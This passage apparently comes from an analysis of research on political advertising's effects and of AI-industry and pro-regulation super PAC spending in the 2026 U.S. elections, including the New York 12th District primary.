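Sides and colleagues found that 100 more ad airings than the other side in the last two months of a campaign gained a presidential candidate only about 0.02 percentage points of the vote. The same lead gained a Senate candidate 0.04 to 0.06 points, a House candidate 0.08 to 0.09 and a candidate for state treasurer about 0.35. Ads seem to do more in lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In one series of surveys, 47% of people could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. The state races that Meta entered therefore look like better value than races for Congress, though the study did not cover state legislatures.

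These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's, because an effect of a tenth of a point is far too small for most field experiments to detect but can add up over thousands of airings. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital ads in a field experiment with more than 1.1 million impressions and also found only a small effect on precinct results.

Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote costs about $200 in Senate races. At that rate, the $40 million Fairshake spent in Ohio in 2024 would have gained Bernie Moreno 200,000 votes, more than the 2% of voters Sherrod Brown needed to win over. But the estimate applies only to a lead in advertising, so any airings Brown's side matched would have gained Moreno nothing. It also uses 2016 ad prices. A shift of about 2,600 airings in that lead, which is very large for a Senate race, moved the vote by only about one point. The ads could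 have decided the race if they went largely unanswered, but probably not otherwise.

The same reasoning favours counter-spending. Sides and colleagues found little evidence that ads become less effective as their number grows, except at very high levels, where the two sides usually air similar numbers. A donor who pays for as many airings as the industry should therefore remove most of the damage in a general election, even if the donor's ads are no better than the industry's.

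### What people say after watching an ad

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports survey experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, a new sample watched one or two campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved people's intended vote by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with a sample that large. They moved opinions of the candidates by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

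The researchers looked for conditions in which ads worked much better and found none. Attack ads moved votes 2.8 points more than positive ads, but the standard error was 1.6, so the difference could be due to chance. Ads from outside groups did about 2 points worse than ads from the candidates' own campaigns, which could also be due to chance.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, had rare access to the complete archive of Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns before they run. The archive held 146 experiments on 617 ads from 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers analysed every test, so campaigns could not hide the ads that failed. All the clients were Democrats or other left-leaning groups, so the results may not carry over to Republican ads.

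In survey experiments, the average ad moved intended votes by 2.3 points in the down-ballot races of 2018, 1.2 points in those of 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Respondents answered right after watching the ad, whereas at home they might ignore it, forget it or see the other side's reply. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* divides the survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field.

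Some ads were much more persuasive than average, but general theories did little to identify them. Knowing whether an ad was negative, offered new facts or tried to make people angry did little to predict its effect, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a campaign may do best to spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing ads. Large networks gain most from testing because they can run the winning ad many times. A network that does not need to talk about AI can test attack ads about immigration, ethics or taxes and run whichever hurts the candidate most.

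If supportive ads work about as well as attack ads, a candidate may lose as many votes when Leading the Future spends $2 million supporting a rival as when it spends $2 million attacking the candidate.

### Primaries

Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, door-to-door visits raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points a week later, nearly three times the average of about 4 points in other primary experiments. An estimate from the last week of the campaign was still 9 points, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

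Another experiment by Kalla and Broockman compared races with and without party labels among the same voters. Canvassers in North Carolina left literature about the race for governor and a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The literature moved the court race by roughly 9 points and the governor's race by 3 or 4, but only the court result was statistically significant. Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may find it easier to threaten officeholders in primaries than in general elections.

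Newer evidence on television is consistent with this. In *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, Bird and Peress (2025) studied contests from 2000 to 2016 and found that negative ads worked better than positive ones. Their online appendix applies the estimates to Al Gore and Bill Bradley in the 2000 Democratic primary. Adding 1,000 rating points of attack ads, enough for the average viewer to see them ten times, moved the predicted vote by about 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for the same amount of positive advertising.

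The 2016 survey experiments don't support the idea that ads work better in primaries. Ads people saw during the primaries changed opinions of candidates slightly less than ads during the general election, by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, though this too could be chance. But most people already had firm views of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas voters in a House primary usually know far less about the candidates. The researchers also asked about votes in the November election, not in the primaries.

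### From airings to votes in a House primary

Suppose that two candidates compete for 60,000 votes in a House primary, and a network's ads put one of them 1,000 airings behind. That gap is plausible, since the Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* counted more than 5,000 broadcast spots before the March 2026 primary in Texas's 34th district.

Sides and colleagues' estimate for House races is about 0.09 points per 100 airings, so 1,000 airings cost the candidate

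10 × 0.09 = 0.9 points, or 0.009 × 60,000 = 540 votes.

The rival gains the same 540 votes, which moves the margin by 1,080. But Sides and colleagues left primary ads out of their data, so the figure is probably too low for a race without party labels.

Bird and Peress's estimate of 2.5 points of the vote per 1,000 rating points gives a much higher figure. Sides and colleagues estimated that one airing was worth three to four rating points in the 2012 presidential race, so a thousand airings would be worth 3,000 to 4,000. The candidate would then lose 7.5 to 10 points, or 4,500 to 6,000 votes. This extrapolates a long way from a famous presidential contest, and the true number for a House race is probably lower.

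Kalla and Broockman's average for primaries falls in between. If a network reaches half the voters, or 30,000 people, once by mail, by phone or at the door, and moves 4% of them, the candidate loses 1,200 votes.

A politician cares more about the chance of winning than about the number of votes. The table converts votes into a chance of winning by assuming that the final margin varies around the expected margin with a standard deviation of 10 points.

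| Estimate | Votes lost out of 60,000 | Fall in chance of winning, tied race | Fall in chance of winning, candidate 20 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides and colleagues, 1,000 airings | 540 | 7 points | 1 point |
| Kalla and Broockman, one contact with half the voters | 1,200 | 16 points | 3 points |
| Bird and Peress, 1,000 airings | 4,500–6,000 | 43–48 points | 29–48 points |

In the earlier example of the 40 legislators, a lone backer of the bill gave in if an attack lowered the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. Every estimate implies a drop larger than that for a candidate in a tied primary, but only the highest estimate, which is also the least reliable, does so for a candidate with a 20-point lead. The ads are therefore a real danger to newcomers in open seats and much less of one to popular incumbents.

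The $200 price of a Senate vote does not apply to a House primary. If it did, the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores would have taken 41,000 votes from him. Nearly every voter who sees an ad in a Senate race can vote in that race, but most television viewers in a city like New York live in another House district. A super PAC there must pay to reach many people who cannot vote in the race, or rely on mail and digital ads.

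### Telling voters who paid

A super PAC has to name itself in its ads, but the name "Think Big" doesn't tell voters that its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. An unfamiliar name may even make an attack ad more effective. Candidates who attack a rival directly risk annoying voters. *Attacks without consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) found in three experiments that candidates gain most when an outside group attacks for them, partly because many voters do not connect the ad with the candidate it helps.

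In an earlier study, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain*, the two political scientists showed people an attack ad from an unknown group, with varying amounts of information about the interests behind it. The attacked candidate gained support when people learned who the donors were.

In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) put information about who paid for the ad into the ad itself. They paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to read about an invented state senate race and watch a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, "Mike Erickson". The ad ended with one of several disclaimers. One named only the group, "USA Forward", and another added that the group does not disclose its donors. A third listed the top donors and their contributions, such as $3 million from "Ted Clayton", and a fourth named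 Erickson's opponent as the sponsor. Some people saw no disclaimer.

Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whatever the disclaimer, and only 16% of people said they would vote for him. Naming the donors reduced the damage about as much as naming his opponent did, but the improvement over an ad with no disclaimer was too small to rule out chance. More people said they would vote for Erickson when they saw the donors' names than when they read that the group kept them private. Neither a disclaimer saying the donors were private nor the ordinary one with the group's name noticeably weakened the attack.

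In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, disclosing a group's donors made its attack ad about as effective as a candidate's own, and ads from groups with small donors did no better than ads from groups with large donors. Donors who favour AI regulation therefore cannot assume voters will forgive an attack ad because of who paid for it.

None of these experiments involved an AI company. Their donors were fictional or unfamiliar, and participants had no reason to connect them with a particular law. A candidate attacked by Leading the Future can say that the money comes from AI investors who dislike a bill the candidate wrote, which may work better than a list of donor names. But reaching the people who saw the ad takes money or a lot of press coverage, and most House candidates have little of either.

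### How much protection a popular position gives

A candidate who supports AI regulation may hope that voters who agree will make up for the votes lost to attack ads. That depends less on how many voters agree than on how many would change their vote over the issue. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 70% of the 60,000 primary voters favour strict rules and 20% oppose them, and that two in a hundred on each side would switch candidates over the issue. The candidate gains 840 votes and loses 240. The net gain of 600 roughly offsets the 540 votes lost to 1,000 airings on the lowest estimate. If only one in 200 would switch, the net gain is 150, which is too small to make up for that loss.

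The Oregon mailing moved about 4% of the voters who already agreed with the group on abortion, an issue on which many people have strong views. That is a rough guide for AI regulation, where the effect is probably smaller because the issue is newer and more technical. Candidates also gain nothing from supporting regulation if their rival appears to support it too. Leading the Future says it wants "sensible guardrails", and any candidate it supports can say the same. Voters would then have to notice the difference between a binding audit and a general promise of safety.

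A poll that only asks whether people want AI regulation does not show how many would base their vote on it. The wording can also determine the result. Most people would probably agree that companies should test dangerous products before selling them, and many of them would also agree that one national rule is better than 50 conflicting ones. A safety group and an industry group could each commission a poll with one of these questions and announce a majority. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI claimed "broad public demand" for a national approach, which is compatible with equally broad demand for strict rules.

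Candidates would learn more from a survey in which people ranked AI against prices, health care and immigration. They would learn even more from one in which people chose between two candidates who differ on AI and several other subjects, after hearing the best attack on each candidate. But respondents would still pay more attention to AI than they do during a campaign.

### What candidates and their advisers are likely to believe

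A cautious candidate can reasonably treat $10 million of hostile spending as more dangerous than any of the single contacts that researchers have tested. Most field experiments measure the effect of one extra letter or visit, and none of them has randomly assigned an entire super PAC campaign to some districts and not to others. Many effects too small to detect could add up to a few points. There are also few experiments on primaries, and those that Kalla and Broockman found all took place close to election day.

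Candidates also hear about ads from people with reasons to overrate them. Kalla and Broockman note that the firms and consultants who profit from campaign advertising argue that its effects are large. Ad tests may reinforce that impression. Swayable tested ads for Democrats in 20 of the 36 House races rated as toss-ups in 2022, and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. An adviser who sees an attack ad move 2% of a test audience may expect a similar effect on the electorate, although the researchers' own conversion would put it at 0.02 percentage points. A network could therefore deter that adviser's candidate with ads that would have changed very few votes.

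## AI super PACs in the 2026 elections

The closest thing to a test of the AI industry's threat is the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026, since no experiment has tried an entire super PAC campaign on voters. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores because of his AI bill. Donors who favour regulation spent more to elect him, but he lost by about four points. The AI networks did not fight over any other race on this scale. In most of their other races, they gave modest support to likely winners.

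### The primary in New York's 12th District

The district covers upper and midtown Manhattan. Its Democratic representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly; Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy heir and social media personality; and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Donald Trump.

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. Its ads left out the RAISE Act and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the federal government on immigration enforcement. Newsday (2026) reports that Bores quit during Trump's first term, citing concerns about that work. His campaign sent Leading the Future a letter calling the ads false and defamatory and demanding that it stop running them. Palantir was an odd subject for a group whose donors include a company linked to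 one of Palantir's founders, but it suited an audience of Manhattan Democrats, who dislike Trump's immigration policy. These voters would probably have approved of a law that restrains AI companies, so an ad about the RAISE Act might have helped Bores.

Bores made the attack a theme of his campaign. He said that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him "because they were afraid", and the story of one legislator against Silicon Valley brought him donations and national press coverage. He also warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. His warning is weak evidence of deterrence, since a candidate under attack wins more sympathy if the attack seems to threaten everyone.

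By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, and Public First had spent about $600,000 supporting Bores. Both networks gave their private polls to the news site Transformer, which published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

| Candidate | Public First's poll, March | Leading the Future's poll, March | Primary, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
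| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | about 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | distant third |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | below third |

Each network had an interest in releasing a poll that made its ads look effective. A third poll, conducted for Conway's campaign, also put Bores at 11%, which makes the lower figure more believable. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, even though he came last of the four in Leading the Future's poll.

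As more money arrived to help Bores, his opponents used it against him. Leading the Future had long said he was Anthropic's candidate, and several rivals repeated the charge in debates. Schlossberg told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and that the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. Bores replied that the race was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who did not. Voters who heard both claims might well have decided that the quarrel was just between rich companies.

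Lasher fit neither version well. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as the man he had just beaten.

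### The money for and against Bores

Published totals for the race differ mainly because they cover different groups. Leading the Future spent a little over $8.1 million against Bores, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), and other post-vote counts are close to that. Estimates of spending in support of him vary more. Sataua gives about $15 million for Public First alone, whereas Rogelberg gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favour AI safety. Most of the difference is probably the $3.5 million or so that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and investor in Anthropic, had pledged separately.

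In a third, lower count, Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. The gap of nearly $2 million between this figure and Sataua's remains unexplained.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, gave $10 million to help Lasher. Gifts to campaigns are capped, so the money must have gone through an outside group.

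| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1–8.2 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |
| Public First | For Bores | $13–15 million |
| Other groups that favour AI safety | For Bores | about $4 million |

Bores had about twice as much AI money on his side as against him. But with Bloomberg's gift included, about $18 million in outside money helped Lasher against Bores, roughly the same amount that helped Bores. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. If equal amounts of advertising roughly cancel out, as research on general elections suggests, the ads may have had little net effect on the result.

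### Deterrent, backfire or draw

Leading the Future named Bores as a target and carried out its threat, and he lost. His loss will deter other politicians only if they believe the ads caused it. The ads could have decided the race, because the four-point gap would have closed if two voters in a hundred had switched from Lasher to Bores. Kalla and Broockman's average effect for primaries implies that one contact with half the electorate could move about that many. But Bores's supporters spent more to reach the same voters, and Rogelberg notes that observers had expected Lasher to win.

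Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, but the Leading the Future network did not take credit for Bores's loss. The network wanted other politicians to fear it, but it passed up its best chance to warn them. Asked about the loss for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode took this restraint as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. It may also have kept quiet because the winner had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target.

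Leading the Future also never attacked Lasher, which suggests that its threat was narrower than its launch statement implied. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties, and Leading the Future then supported the final version. A legislator in another state could reasonably conclude that co-sponsoring a safety bill is fairly safe but writing a strict one is risky. The threat may therefore discourage legislators from writing strict bills, even if it changes few votes.

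Calvin thinks the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". That rise is weaker evidence of a backlash than it sounds, because every serious candidate gains as undecided voters make up their minds. Between Leading the Future's March poll and the primary, Bores gained about 24 points while Lasher gained 33. Measured from Public First's poll, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 20. Bores led Lasher in both polls but finished behind him. The attack could still have helped Bores if something else, such as Bloomberg's money, helped Lasher more, but there is no sign of this in the polls.

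The argument for a backfire is stronger for donors. Larsen said his decision to spend "resulted directly" from what he described as OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who want regulation. Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which included the primary. Its organisers credited a growing backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). They had an interest in that explanation, though the timing fits it.

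An attack that brings its target more money than the attacker spends may do no harm, but the next candidate has less to fear only if donors are as generous again. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon". A state legislator with no national profile could not count on $15 million in support.

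Before anyone voted, Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." Kovacevich thinks both sides failed, because Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First could not claim to have elected a vocal champion.

Of the three readings, a draw most accurately describes who holds the seat. This reading depends on Lasher putting as much work into AI law as Bores would have, which nobody can check until the new Congress meets. The draw also matters less to other politicians than to the donors, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next strict bill will look at Bores's loss.

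### A record made mostly of support

Sataua, using White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation dispute spent a combined $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. About 30% of that went to the fight over Bores.

Leading the Future won nearly everywhere else it spent during the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries and two were still waiting for theirs, according to CNBC. Only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost. That is a 96% win rate in decided races, or slightly higher if Bores's defeat counts as a win. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Both networks did so well because they mostly avoided opposing each other and, as Kovacevich observes, usually supported incumbents. Their win rates, like Fairshake's, mainly reflect which races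 they chose.

Leading the Future's support for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas, was typical. The Texas Tribune reports that its Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an ad that called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The ad's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. In Utah, the network's Democratic affiliate told voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA".

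*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Public First's affiliates also praised Trump to Republicans and criticised him to Democrats. As with Fairshake's ads in 2024, voters were therefore not judging the industry's policies. However, a deterrent has to reach politicians and their staff, who can look up who paid for the ads.

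Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, compared with an average of about $600,000 in each race where it supported a candidate. The support leaned Republican. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups that want faster AI development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million.

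A supporter of strict rules who loses to an incumbent with this kind of help may never connect the defeat with AI.

### How often anyone attacked over AI policy

Leading the Future ran a substantial attack campaign against only one candidate, Bores. Its motive concerned AI, but the ads were about Palantir.

Groups that favour regulation or are sceptical of AI attacked more people:

- Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican running for the House in North Carolina. Leading the Future had earlier spent $509,000 supporting her in the primary.
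- The Public First network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.
- Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports AI regulation, bought $2.5 million of ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

The first two amounts come from White. All four candidates lost. By Rouhandeh's count, groups sceptical of AI had spent nearly $10 million opposing candidates by the end of October, including $9 million against Republicans. Measured by number of targets, politicians friendly to the industry were more likely to face an attack than those who wanted to regulate it.

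Some of these attacks were not punishment for a position on AI. A Democratic group has good reason to attack a Republican senator in a close race whatever he thinks of AI. Husted had moved some way towards the sceptics, sponsoring a bill to stop consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Sceptics still spent more against him than against any other candidate, much as Fairshake opposed Brown despite his softer tone on crypto.

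The attack on Buckhout has a clearer link to AI, because Guardrails Alliance chose its targets by who had paid for their campaigns. Curi (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, that the group went after AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Among attacks clearly connected to AI policy or AI money, the best documented are those on Bores on one side and Buckhout on the other, which gives other politicians very little to learn from in a $79 million campaign.

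### The retreat from contested races

After New York, the two main networks largely avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general elections, and Public First $1.1 million, nearly all of it in the previous few days. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Bot Mutiny adds that 31% of Leading the Future's general election money, about $2.3 million, was in competitive races, all of it spent on a single Senate candidate in South Carolina.

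Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's questions about the retreat, so the explanations come from outsiders. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed data centres in their community, and more than three quarters of people in a CNN poll were worried about the growth of AI.

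Money from AI super PACs may also have become a burden to the candidates it supports. In a poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Few people may vote on the issue, however. A survey of more than 6,000 people by the pollster David Shor's firm found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. Even so, these results could lead a nervous candidate to ask the network to stay away.

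Super PACs also have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to public opinion. Ads persuade fewer people in general elections than in primaries, and the parties are already buying a lot of airtime in the closest races. A network with an affiliate for each party also has reason to avoid contests that could decide who controls Congress, because whichever party it hurts may write the AI law. By the autumn, the Democrats were likely to be the party writing it.

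Shortage of money is the least convincing explanation, because the network still had $34 million in October even without Greg Brockman's second donation.

The retreat made the threat look much weaker to candidates in swing seats. They could campaign for AI regulation in the autumn of 2026 without facing a serious attack from the industry's largest network, even though it had plenty of cash. The unspent $20 million could still deter candidates in 2028, when it would pay for two campaigns of the size the network first promised against Bores.

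### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

The exception to the retreat was Darline Graham, a Republican who joined the Senate in July 2026 to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Sataua reports that American Mission and Building the Future, two committees in Leading the Future's network, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Rouhandeh puts the total at $4.5 million, based on filings available in October, and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. The committees spent part of the money on her primary runoff. By Rouhandeh's figure, the industry's groups spent more than three times as much supporting Graham as they spent supporting any other candidate.

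Rouhandeh doubts that the network chose the senator for an outstanding record on AI, since she had been in the Senate for only a few months. However, she had said "We need to build data centers" in an August debate, when many Republicans were avoiding the subject. The network probably saw a seat in a strongly Republican state as an inexpensive way to gain a grateful senator.

Her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, constantly called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. An outside group that supported Democratic Senate candidates used the nickname in an ad claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". A New York Times/Siena poll on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won, 51.1% to 46.7%.

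Andrews used donors' names to attack the candidate who benefited from their money, which was a better use of the names than the disclosure experiments had tested. It helped that data centres are easy to understand. People who have never heard of a frontier model may have strong views about a data centre near their home and about their electricity bill. Stan reports that on the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

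Voters choosing a candidate, though, weigh more issues than they do in a ballot measure on data centres. When Andrews listed what voters wanted from a senator, she began with lower costs and an end to the war with Iran, and she also attacked Graham as the choice of Washington insiders. In June, Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, won his primary against a challenger who made Moore's position on a huge data centre project a central issue. Moore had stressed the national security value of data centres and declined to oppose the project.

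Graham's loss is weak evidence of what happens to candidates who want to regulate AI, because Leading the Future was trying to protect an ally rather than punish an opponent. It is still indirectly relevant to deterrence, because politicians who stay silent about AI may want the industry's support as well as fear its attacks, and that support looks less valuable after South Carolina.

### Alliance for a Better Future

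Some accounts of the industry's losses also include Alliance for a Better Future, a group that White describes as conservative and lists among the AI spenders. It spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in the Michigan Senate race, $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa. It also bought an ad in Kansas, where AI groups spent $81,000 supporting Roger Marshall. All four Republicans lost.

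Alliance for Better Future's stated aims are nearly the opposite of Leading the Future's. In its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (23 March 2026), the group promised to spend at least eight figures that year to protect children, workers and creators. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of spending on politics to win "regulatory and legal amnesty". Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation and several family policy and child protection groups.

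The council's chair is Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass. He traces the group to a chat among conservatives who opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he sums up the group's position as "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress may override state laws only if it passes strong protections of its own.

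Neither the announcement nor Littlejohn's account names a donor, connects the group to Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI, or rules out money from another part of the technology industry. The Kansas ad makes it harder to tell which side the group is on. White reports that the ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". This sounds much more like the industry's message than like a campaign for safeguards, but the ad may have been an appeal to Republican voters by people who mainly distrust regulation by Democrats.

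The group's spending, a little over $2 million in the four races, therefore shouldn't be counted as spending by the industry or by the donors who oppose it. Leaving it out considerably reduces the number of November defeats attributed to the industry. Marshall had help from one group that says it wants AI safeguards, while another, Tomorrow Together, paid for ads against him. Both groups seem to have cared more about party than about AI.

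### Results in a Democratic year

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so Republicans supported by a super PAC network in close races were likely to lose regardless of what voters thought of AI. The table lists the main general elections in which a candidate whom an AI group had supported faced serious opposition.

| Race | Candidate supported | Group and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Lost |
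| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Lost |
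| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | AI groups, $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, about $270,000 | Won |

The Democrat won in all of these races that had a Democratic candidate. Ricketts, the only Republican to win, ran against an independent. Anyone who knew each candidate's party could have predicted the results without knowing who paid for the ads or what the funders wanted from AI law.

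In White's first count after the election, the side supported by crypto and AI money lost nine of 12 competitive races. This count has the same problem, and it also combines two industries. Most of the money on the losing side was the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio.

Democrats took Republican Senate seats in both South Carolina and Kansas, two strongly Republican states, but AI groups spent 60 times as much supporting the Republican in South Carolina as in Kansas. In Texas, another Republican state, Democrat James Talarico won a Senate race for which White lists crypto money but no AI money. Andrews could therefore have won even if AI groups had not supported Graham, but it is just as possible that Graham would have lost by more.

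AI may have contributed to the national swing. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. If that is right, some Republicans lost votes over AI even where no AI group spent money, and comparing states with and without AI money would miss that effect.

Spending by pro-regulation groups did not reliably win races either. In Florida's 25th District, the industry network Leading the Future supported the Democratic incumbent, Moskowitz, and the pro-regulation network Public First supported his Republican challenger. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but Moskowitz won by five points.

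## What counter-spending by safety-aligned donors did

Donors who favour AI regulation spent more on the 2026 elections than the industry network they opposed. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by their super PACs at $44.4 million and the industry's at $27.9 million. The industry figure looks low, because Leading the Future's filings already showed $37.6 million in October, but the pro-regulation donors still spent more. Their largest effort was for Alex Bores in New York, who lost. They faced no other substantial industry attack on a supporter of regulation, so most of their other spending had some purpose besides defence.

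### The donors and their groups

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future launched. The network has one affiliate for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, as well as Public First PAC, which can support either. Much of its money comes through its 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action. Koltai found that the group had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, or $24.3 million in all. Because Public First Action does not have to name its donors, the public knows less about who paid for the network's ads than about who paid for Leading the Future's.

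Guardrails Alliance mainly opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. It became known for its donors who work at OpenAI. Seven current employees had given it more than $215,000 by July, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.5 million supporting Bores. But by October Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and its own 501(c)(4) group, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The employ, gifts known in July were about 2% of that total. Gage lists two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, among the other donors.

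Chris Larsen, whose super PAC is called You Can Push Back, co-founded Ripple, one of the chief backers of Fairshake. Ripple had helped fund the crypto industry's threats to candidates, and Larsen was now funding resistance to similar threats from the AI industry. His super PAC spent $3.3 million supporting Bores and $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado, according to Roll Call. If groups that favour AI safety spent about $19 million in New York, as Fearn also reports, subtracting Larsen's share and Dream NYC's leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the lower of the two published estimates.

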